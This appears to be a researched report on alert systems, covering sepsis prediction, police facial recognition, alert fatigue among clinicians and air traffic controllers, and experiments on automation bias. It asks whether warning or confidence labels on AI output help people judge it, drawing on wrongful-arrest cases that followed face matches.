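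These percentages count each patient's stay once, but clinicians may see many alerts during a stay. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every score above the cut-off separately, sepsis followed within four hours in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a Boston-area hospital network. The model's second version gave six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction. A hospital that quotes the per-patient figure to its nurses may lead them to expect far fewer false alerts than they will see.

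Hospitals can silence further alerts for some hours after the first. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low. In Boston, silencing alerts made the predictions hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts suppressed later alerts as sepsis approached.

Their results by age also show that an alert's reliability depends on the false-alarm rate as well as on how rare the condition is. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0 against 0.7 per cent), yet alerts were true less often for the older group (13.7 against 22.9 per cent). The false-alarm rate was 32 per cent for the older group and under 1 per cent for the younger, presumably because older patients without sepsis are often ill in ways that resemble it. A false-alarm rate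 measured on one population may therefore be badly wrong for another.

The Boston hospitals ran the model without showing its alerts to clinicians, but clinicians in the four-system study saw them. An alert could therefore prompt the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look more accurate than it was, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the model.

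### Face recognition in crowds

Alerts for rare events can still be reliable if the false-alarm rate is low enough. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system in 2024–25 were true, a positive predictive value of 99.5 per cent. The system produced about one true alert for every 1,450 faces scanned and one false alert for every 300,000.

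The ten false alerts also went through a human check. Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. It does not say whether officers recognised the four as mistakes or lost them in the crowd. An officer on the street can at least compare the picture with the person, as British Transport Police describe in an account of their own trial.

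In that trial, held in London railway stations, the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026 and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), in which the campaign group Big Brother Watch relays a report by the newspaper Metro. The false alert rate is close to the Metropolitan Police's, although a single event is too few to measure a rate well. But at the Metropolitan Police's rate of true alerts, the stations would have produced more than 200. Perhaps few wanted people passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed them. The figures are interim, since Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the trial now runs until November.

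A police force can raise the share of wanted people among the faces it scans by putting its cameras where such people are more likely to be. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon, in south London, for a trial of fixed cameras because of its high crime rate. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Metropolitan Police say the trial led to more than 170 arrests.

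Official guidance allows many more false alerts. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, suggests a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent or less in most scenarios. At 0.1 per cent, the Metropolitan Police's 3 million scans would have produced about 3,000 false alerts, more than the number of true alerts, and the station cameras would have produced about 330 without finding anyone.

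## How frequent false alarms change the response

A long run of false alerts can wear down even a careful reviewer like the one in the school district example. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

People may learn from frequent false alarms that an alert means little. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described this in 1984 as the "cry wolf" phenomenon. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a traffic display warned them of possible collisions. As the warnings became less reliable, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the tracking task. They apparently shifted their effort to where it was more useful, which is a reasonable response unless the warning is real.

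Alerts also divide attention, because each one takes time and thought that the person needs for other alerts and for the job. This can happen even if every alert is true. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe a randomized trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut recipients' odds of recalling the content by 41 per cent.

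People can get into the habit of closing alerts before reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism that leads clinicians to overlook true alerts along with false ones. Badly timed alerts encourage the habit. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they open a patient's chart with a specific goal, so a prompt at that moment to update the resuscitation status is not a priority. The habit may well persist after the alerts improve, because people who no longer read them will not notice the improvement.

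Finally, people may respond to about the same proportion of alerts as prove true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

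Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them. She will respond to about 6 true alarms and 19 false ones, and ignore the other 19 true ones. About 62 of her choices will be correct, compared with 75 if she ignored every alarm. If missing a true alarm is far worse than responding to a false one, she should respond to all 100. Either responding to all the alarms or ignoring them all will do at least as well as responding to a random quarter, and which is better depends on the action threshold.

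A response rate that matches the share of true alarms does not prove that someone is guessing. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, a person who investigates all 100 and acts only on the true ones responds to 25.

### Override rates in medicine

Clinicians dismiss most medication alerts. Ancker and colleagues give a range of 49 to 96 per cent, from a 2006 review. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a much more recent review, cites the same range from a different source and adds a median of 87 per cent for drug interaction alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the usual explanations.

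To investigate why clinicians dismiss alerts, Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software produced about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and 0.0 per cent of the drug alerts.

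Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent fall in the likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, was associated with a 10 per cent fall. Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to dismiss reminders.

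Clinicians who had already dismissed a reminder dismissed 88 per cent of its repeats. For repeated drug alerts, the figure was 99.9 per cent. This looks like habit, but it may also be good judgment, because a doctor who had a sound reason for prescribing two drugs together in March probably still has that reason in June.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitization, a steady fall in the response to an alert as its novelty wears off. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak and then a drop. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier study, doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial did fall, from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians in Ancker's study were already receiving thousands of alerts a year, so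 they may have been too fatigued for six new ones to make a visible difference.

### Justified dismissals and missed alerts

A high override rate is worrying only if some of the dismissed alerts mattered. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes an American hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 per cent of these clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. A doctor who dismissed only the other 44 would have an override rate of 92 per cent, eight points below that of a doctor who dismissed every alert.

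An alert can also be accurate but useless. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts from one hospital's software were accurate, but many were not relevant to the patient. For example, two drugs may interact, but the doctor already knows this and is monitoring the patient's blood.

Prescribers do accept alerts that give them new information. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned prescribers when a patient's genes affected how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. They accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent. They accepted only 40 per cent when records showed that the patient had already had such a painkiller and, by subtraction, 96 per cent for the other patients. The prescribers were plainly not dismissing these alerts at random,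 although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe for the patient.

The best evidence that fatigue causes harm comes from studies that count only inappropriate dismissals. In one study cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts reviewed patients' charts to decide which dismissals of drug-interaction alerts had been inappropriate. The only factor associated with an inappropriate dismissal was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Ancker and colleagues could not separate appropriate from inappropriate dismissals in their own data because it included more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand.

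The same problem affects studies of whether fewer alerts produce better responses. When one hospital removed irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. Suppose they had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that nobody ever accepted. They would now accept 7 of 50, or 14 per cent, and override the other 86 per cent. To show that attention improved, researchers would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the removal. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission later cut the volume by 75 per cent and reported better acceptance, but the removal of alerts that staff rarely accepted could also explain that result.

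Staff still benefited in both cases because they had fewer useless messages to close. Other proposals include grading alerts by severity and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor usually dismisses. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that these are feasible. However, a program that suppresses alerts based on past behaviour risks learning from a doctor's careless dismissals as well as the justified ones.

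### Missing what is rare

A reviewer who receives mostly false alerts is searching for a few true ones, and people are bad at finding rare things even when no alarm is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) by varying how often the target was present in a search task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when the target was present in 50 per cent of searches, and 30 per cent when it was present in 1 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

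The effect may be larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Experts are also susceptible to missing rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer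 cases*. Some of this difference may be because readers try harder in a special session.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand much more evidence before reporting one, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. They typically miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. A reviewer affected in this way would reject more of the false alerts and more of the true ones, which is an improvement only if missed events do little harm.

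The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people matched unfamiliar faces, as police examiners do, and showed the rarity effect only when given feedback. Most reviewers of alerts get no such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. The published effect may also be inflated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts.

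Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. When people sort items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they may start to include milder cases in it. A school reviewer who almost never sees a real threat might count angry jokes as threats and so confirm more false alerts. Caruso and colleagues note that in visual search, removing feedback has usually weakened or eliminated the cautious shift but has not reversed it.

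People may miss rare targets partly because they stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10 per cent of searches for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The researchers still believe that rarity also has some direct effect. They could not assign people to daydream, so the evidence that mind wandering causes the misses is weaker than the title suggests. But the explanation fits earlier eye-tracking studies, in which people often missed rare targets because they never looked directly at them.

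### Air traffic controllers

Frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore alerts. Air traffic controllers' radar software raises a conflict alert when it projects that two aircraft are about to lose separation, meaning come closer than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, and aircraft did not lose separation more often there. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

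*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier report for the Federal Aviation Administration, also found that controllers often acted before an alert. At the centres that handle en route aircraft, controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts in the sample, and no operational error occurred in those cases. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time. The report estimates that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances. This is higher than the 47 per cent figure because it includes alerts that were technically valid but gave the controller no useful information.

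Controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can spot most conflicts without an alert and can check a doubtful one by looking at two aircraft already on their screen. A nurse caring for one patient cannot watch the monitors of five others, so an alarm may be her only reason to go to a bedside. Results on hospital wards are correspondingly worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some, hospitals had disabled alarms because of earlier alarm fatigue among nurses.

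The response may also depend on what share of the alerts are true and whether the false ones discredit other alarms. About half of the alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true, so ignoring them would have been foolish, whereas a clinician loses little by ignoring a typical drug alert. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. The paper suggests that such alerts could lead controllers to disregard other warnings with the same sound.

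The American results do not rule out that frequent false alarms desensitize controllers. Five facilities are few to compare, and the comparison would not reveal desensitization that was equal everywhere. The Federal Aviation Administration had commissioned the 2007 report after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Such failures are rare enough that a sample of a few hundred could easily include none. Allendoerfer and colleagues still recommended that reducing nuisance alerts be a top priority.

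### Why people both ignore alerts and over-rely on them

Alert fatigue and over-reliance can both come from not examining the case. Someone who is busy or bored saves effort by giving the answer that is usually right. The aid in Skitka's simulator was right 94 per cent of the time, so students could save effort by following it without checking the gauge. The New York clinicians received drug alerts that seldom changed anything, so they could save effort by dismissing them without looking at the chart.

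On this account, the same person could rely too much on one system and be fatigued by another, and could switch from fatigue to over-reliance as a system improved. A hospital that removed most of its false alerts would probably miss fewer true ones, but its doctors might also become more likely to follow the false alerts that remained. That is still an improvement if few remain and the consequences are mild, but it is less attractive where a false alert leads to an arrest. The account does not explain every error, since some people examine the evidence but weigh it wrongly.

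The New York study also gives reason to doubt that more warnings will help. The median clinician received about three reminders per visit and accepted about 20 per cent of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder reduced the acceptance rate by 30 per cent, to 14 per cent, she would accept 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than before, while spending time on an extra reminder. This assumes that the link between more reminders and lower acceptance, found by comparing clinicians, also holds when one clinician's reminders increase, which the study could not test.

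Low-grade alerts can fail almost completely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's lowest grade of alert, a reminder, stopped only 517 of 52,146 questionable prescriptions (about 1 per cent). The next grade, a warning, stopped 54 per cent. The grades covered different kinds of problem, so wording and display cannot explain the whole difference, but prescribers had little reason to study a message the hospital had ranked lowest.

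An advisory label does not add another alert, so it should interrupt people less than a fourth reminder does. But if the same sentence appears on every alert, true or false, it doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check, and she will soon be used to seeing it. A grade that varies with the strength of the evidence gives her a reason to look harder at some alerts than at others. Allendoerfer and colleagues similarly recommended that controllers' alerts become more conspicuous as a conflict becomes more urgent.

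## Advisory labels in experiments and in police work

An identical label on every alert cannot show people which alerts to check, but it might remind them to check. Skitka tested this in another experiment with the flight simulator. Half of the crews had a monitoring aid that added the word "Verify" to each instruction, and the other half had the same aid without the word.

Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pilot in each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

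Skitka also varied the briefing. She told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others that they must. She told the remaining crews that they, too, must verify every instruction, and she explained automation bias and how to avoid omission and commission errors. As in the earlier experiment, all the crews knew that the aid was fallible.

Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

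| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| **Crews could verify** | 3.84 |
| **Crews must verify** | 3.31 |
| **Crews must verify, with automation bias explained** | 2.59 |

Only the briefing had a significant effect on these commission errors; the word "Verify" and the second crew member did not. Nothing Skitka varied changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6, although her explanation of automation bias covered them too.

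The label may have reduced errors even though the experiment found no significant effect. Skitka does not give separate averages for crews with and without it, so nobody can work out how much difference it made. But the number of crews and the spread of their scores roughly indicate how large an effect the experiment could have detected. With 48 crews on each side, it would reliably have detected a label that prevented about one commission error per crew, or a third of the total. It would have had only about one chance in four of detecting a label that prevented half an error per crew. A single printed word costs almost nothing, so even that small a benefit might be worth having.

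The benefit of explaining automation bias is also less certain than it looks. The crews who received the explanation were ordered to verify as well, so they should be compared with the crews who received only the order. The two groups differed by 0.72 errors. Skitka reports that this difference was statistically significant, but if each group had 32 crews, the spread of scores she gives makes it only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The difference between the crews with the explanation and those who could verify but were not ordered to is much more convincing, at three standard errors, but it combines the effects of the explanation and the order.

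She also reports no results for the aid's correct instructions, so it is unclear whether crews who had heard about automation bias checked the gauges more often or became slower to follow any instruction. Even these crews followed 43 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions.

The participants were students with no flying experience, and no passengers were at risk. Professionals might take a label more seriously, although a companion study at NASA found that pilots flying in pairs made the same kinds of error. But the students saw the label on only four flights, so they had little time to get used to it. A label that staff see every day for years would probably be less effective.

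One possible reason for the weak effect is that "Verify" gave the crews no new information and did not help them check the gauges any faster while they were busy with the tracking task.

### General warnings

Many labels on AI products state that the system can make mistakes but don't tell readers to verify its output. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings of this kind in three experiments.

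Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI system displayed its diagnosis above each picture. It diagnosed 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of which had the same 60/40 split of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

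In an experiment with 175 university students, one group read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a control group read neither figure. The other two experiments recruited people online and used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible", may be biased and can make wrong recommendations. One of these also had a group that worked without the AI throughout.

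The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Participants | Message | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **175 students** | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| **198 people online** | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **243 people online** | General warning | 32% | 15% |
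| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The students who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong made fewer mistakes than those who read no figure, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. But that conclusion depends on comparing the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups, which did not differ significantly. The earlier research they describe is divided. In one study, people who had seen either figure were less willing to accept an AI's advice than people who had seen neither, and it made no difference which figure they saw.

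The general warning nearly halved the mistakes in the experiment with 198 people. When Vicente and Matute repeated it with the same text, mistakes fell only from 35 to 32 per cent, which was not significant. In the two experiments combined, mistakes fell from about 32 to 24 per cent. That is a useful reduction if it is real, but people who never had the AI made the mistake only 4 per cent of the time. In the repeat experiment, the warning therefore removed only three of the roughly 31 percentage points that the AI's bad advice had added to the error rate.

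Vicente and Matute still credit the warning with some protection after the AI was turned off. People who had used the AI without a warning then made significantly more mistakes than people who had never used it, while those who had read the warning did not. But the warned and unwarned groups again did not differ significantly from each other. The drop from 24 to 15 per cent may be a real benefit, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

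These participants had passed a practice test on the rule before they saw any advice, yet many kept repeating the AI's error after the advice stopped. A reviewer who has worked with a detector for months may likewise come to make the same mistakes it does, which would make her a less independent check on it.

The warnings seem to have led people to reject more wrong advice without making them noticeably worse at the pictures that the AI got right. However, the task could hardly have shown such a decline, because most of the pictures were so easy that people who ignored the AI would still have diagnosed them correctly. The exception was one type of picture in the last experiment, which people without the AI got wrong 13 per cent of the time. With correct advice, people who had read the warning got it wrong 5 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who had not. That is reassuring,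 but a nurse with a sepsis alert or a guard with a gun alert often has a much harder judgement to make, and distrust could do more harm.

People followed the bad advice even though they expected the AI to make some mistakes. The students who had read no figure estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, which was closer to the true 17 per cent than the other two groups' estimates, but they made the most mistakes. The students in Skitka's simulator also knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway.

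A warning can also increase checking without improving the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to play recruiters for two jobs, the head of a marketing department and the manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, a software dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants chose five. The researchers had made the software overrate two applicants per job who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' profiles.

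One group read beforehand that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A second group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

For the marketing job, people with the error warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8 in the control group. For the other job, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on most other measures of checking, or in the quality of their choices. Each job had five suitable applicants. People with the warning chose an average of 4.39 of them for each job, while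 the control group chose 4.10 for the marketing job and 4.46 for the other.

The control group was already choosing well, which left little room for improvement. Some of the extra checking also went to the chatbot conversations, which contained answers to a personality questionnaire and could not reveal the planted mistakes. A warning to check everything does not identify where the software is likely to fail. A label that named a known weakness, such as academic titles that the software does not recognise, might direct people's attention better, though Kupfer and colleagues did not test one.

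People with the error warning did think they had decided better, rating their decisions 4.26 on a five-point scale, against 3.72 in the control group. Two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had checked, so part of the difference may reflect more thorough checking. The rest is a reason for caution, because a reviewer who feels she has been careful may be harder to persuade that she is wrong.

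The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices, although it included an order to verify, much like the one Skitka gave her crews. It was a weak form of accountability, since participants faced no consequences for choosing badly.

Some people may even trust a system more because it carries a disclaimer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice, some of which had a disclaimer. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. This effect is plausible, but the survey provides very little evidence for it. Todkar asked people how much they trusted each passage and did not observe whether they acted on anything false. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference. The question about how much the disclaimer influenced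 people also seems to have measured something else, because people who saw a passage with no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold type.

### Graded labels

In warning design, a likelihood alarm is a system that grades each alert by how likely the event is. Whether the grades help people depends on how well they separate true alerts from false ones.

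Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are true. It labels 25 of the alerts "likely" and the other 75 "possible". Staff act on every "likely" alert and dismiss the rest.

| | Informative grades | Uninformative grades |
|---|---|---|
| **True alerts among the 25 marked "likely"** | 15 | 5 |
| **True alerts among the 75 marked "possible"** | 5 | 15 |
| **Share of false alerts that staff dismiss** | 88% | 75% |
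| **Share of true alerts that staff dismiss** | 25% | 75% |

Staff behave the same way in both columns. When the grades are informative, they dismiss most of the false alerts and keep most of the true ones, but when the grades are uninformative, the result is no better than dismissing three-quarters of the alerts at random. A manager could not tell the two systems apart just by seeing that staff were paying attention to the grades.

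Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is a good or bad guide to whether it is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label saying the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The AI answered about half of the puzzles correctly. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26 per cent, so the AI's advice was useful but often wrong.

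The label was a good guide on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven others, where it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. On the remaining five, it showed moderate confidence. After participants saw the AI's answers, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with good labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

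People evidently used the labels, following the AI's advice more when it expressed high confidence and less when it expressed low confidence. Whether this helped depended on the label's accuracy. High confidence made people more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own for a wrong one, and low confidence made them more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right.

The experiment does not show that labels are better than no labels, because every answer carried one. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder or come at a worse time. Scores also depend on how many answers in each set were right, since wrong advice can seldom improve them. The gap between 20 and 2 points is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it, but its exact size means little.

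Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tended to trust an AI's recommendations when its confidence score was above 80 per cent and to be more sceptical when it was below 60 per cent. This is sensible if the scores are reliable. But another study found that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes helped people make better decisions, because people do not always use accurate probabilities well. Fregosi and colleagues think this is too risky where mistakes are serious. Their own results support this view, since the most harmful labels were those that exaggerated the AI's confidence in a wrong answer.

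Users are unlikely to notice that a label is misleading. Participants rated the AI's help as only slightly more useful when its confidence was a good guide than when it was a bad one (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Ratings depended more on the level of confidence, with 2.48 for highly confident answers and 1.87 for slightly confident ones. A supplier that judged its labels by customer satisfaction would therefore have reason to make them sound more certain, whatever the effect on decisions.

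Checking the labels against the facts is a better way to judge them. A label is well calibrated if the alerts that carry it are true as often as it implies, so that 60 per cent of the alerts marked "60 per cent likely" are true. But a label that is well calibrated in one place may not be in another. In the example above, 15 of the 25 alerts marked "likely" were true and 10 were false. In a place where the event was only a tenth as common, the same software and the same amount of monitoring would produce about 1.5 true alerts and 10 false ones with that label, so only 13 per cent of the "likely" alerts would be true.

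The face recognition software that police use ranks candidates from most to least similar and often scores each one, so its results grade the candidates even when nobody intends the grades as advice. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) recounts a 2012 study which found that fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match with prints at the top of a computer's list. The Post's investigation also found a police report that called an uncorroborated face match a "100% match", which no similarity score can justify.

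### Facial recognition leads

Michigan's label is one of the most explicit of those that present a face match as an investigative lead. Clare Garvie describes it in a 2023 guide in the magazine of NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. The Michigan State Police state in capital letters at the top of each report that it is "not a positive identification" but "an investigative lead only", that it is not probable cause to arrest and that further investigation is needed.

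A match from Michigan's system nonetheless led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams (not the Trevis Williams arrested in New York) over watches stolen from an expensive shop. A state examiner had picked him from hundreds of candidates. Explaining her choice in a deposition, she said, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". Detectives then asked a woman who had not witnessed the theft to watch the video and choose the thief from a set of photographs, and she chose Williams. Detroit later paid him $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant for someone the software has identified.

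The detectives did investigate further, as the label called for, but like the detectives in the New York case, they only tested the same resemblance again. The label did not specify what kind of evidence would count, so even this could seem to comply with it.

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, did even less before they arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery. According to Garvie, their only further step was to have a detective who had not witnessed the crime compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. Woodbridge settled his lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

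St. Louis's policy on face recognition warns that the results are "nonscientific" and prohibits using them as the sole basis for any decision. A detective there searched with a blurred picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, whom police wanted for beating a security guard. Christopher Gatlin was one of the results. Eight months after the attack, officers showed photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man. An officer then encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin.

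That identification was the only other evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. In court, Gatlin's lawyer asked the lead detective whether he considered these steps a reliable way to identify a suspect, and the detective said he did not.

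Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The software had identified him correctly, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque at the same branch on the same day. A label that only warned of false matches would not have helped him, but one that required evidence linking him to the crime would have applied. The time of the transaction or his bank records could have exposed the mistake.

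The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records of 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

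The figure of 15 out of 23 is a count of departments, not arrests, so a department that made one such arrest in years of searches counts the same as one that did so every week. The 23 are also not a random sample, since they were the ones that kept detailed records and agreed to share them. If the other 52 departments never made such an arrest, the proportion across all 75 would be 20 per cent, and if they all did, it would be 89 per cent. The count also depends on what qualifies as independent evidence. The newspaper did not accept an officer's own comparison of two photographs, which is reasonable for the same reasons as in the Detroit case, though some police disagree.

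Most of the departments declined to answer questions. Some denied arresting anyone based on face recognition alone but provided no details or documents. Others replied that officers can judge whether two photographs show the same person. Garvie cites research to the contrary, in which people were poor at matching unfamiliar faces and experienced officers did no better than anyone else. A spokeswoman for St. Louis County police said the force trains officers to find independent evidence and requires a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest.

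In Florence, Kentucky, police had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods". One of the four cases ended in a guilty plea to theft, and the other three were still pending. The plea suggests that an arrest that disregards the label can still be of the right person, but it does not prove it. Parks, who was innocent, considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence.

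The cases show that a label is not enough to prevent wrongful arrests, but they also suggest that its advice is sound. The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests that followed face matches, and in every case police had failed to independently connect the person to the crime. It concluded that basic steps such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos would probably have cleared most of the people arrested.

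It is unclear how much the label helps, because there is no comparison with similar cases that lacked one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that detectives in one state receive 1,000 false matches a year, and that they would arrest 100 of these people without a label but arrest 20 with it. Reporters would find 20 wrongful arrests, all after labelled matches, and might well conclude that detectives ignore labels. They would not see the 80 arrests that the label prevented. They would also find 20 wrongful arrests if the label had no effect and detectives would have arrested 20 people anyway.

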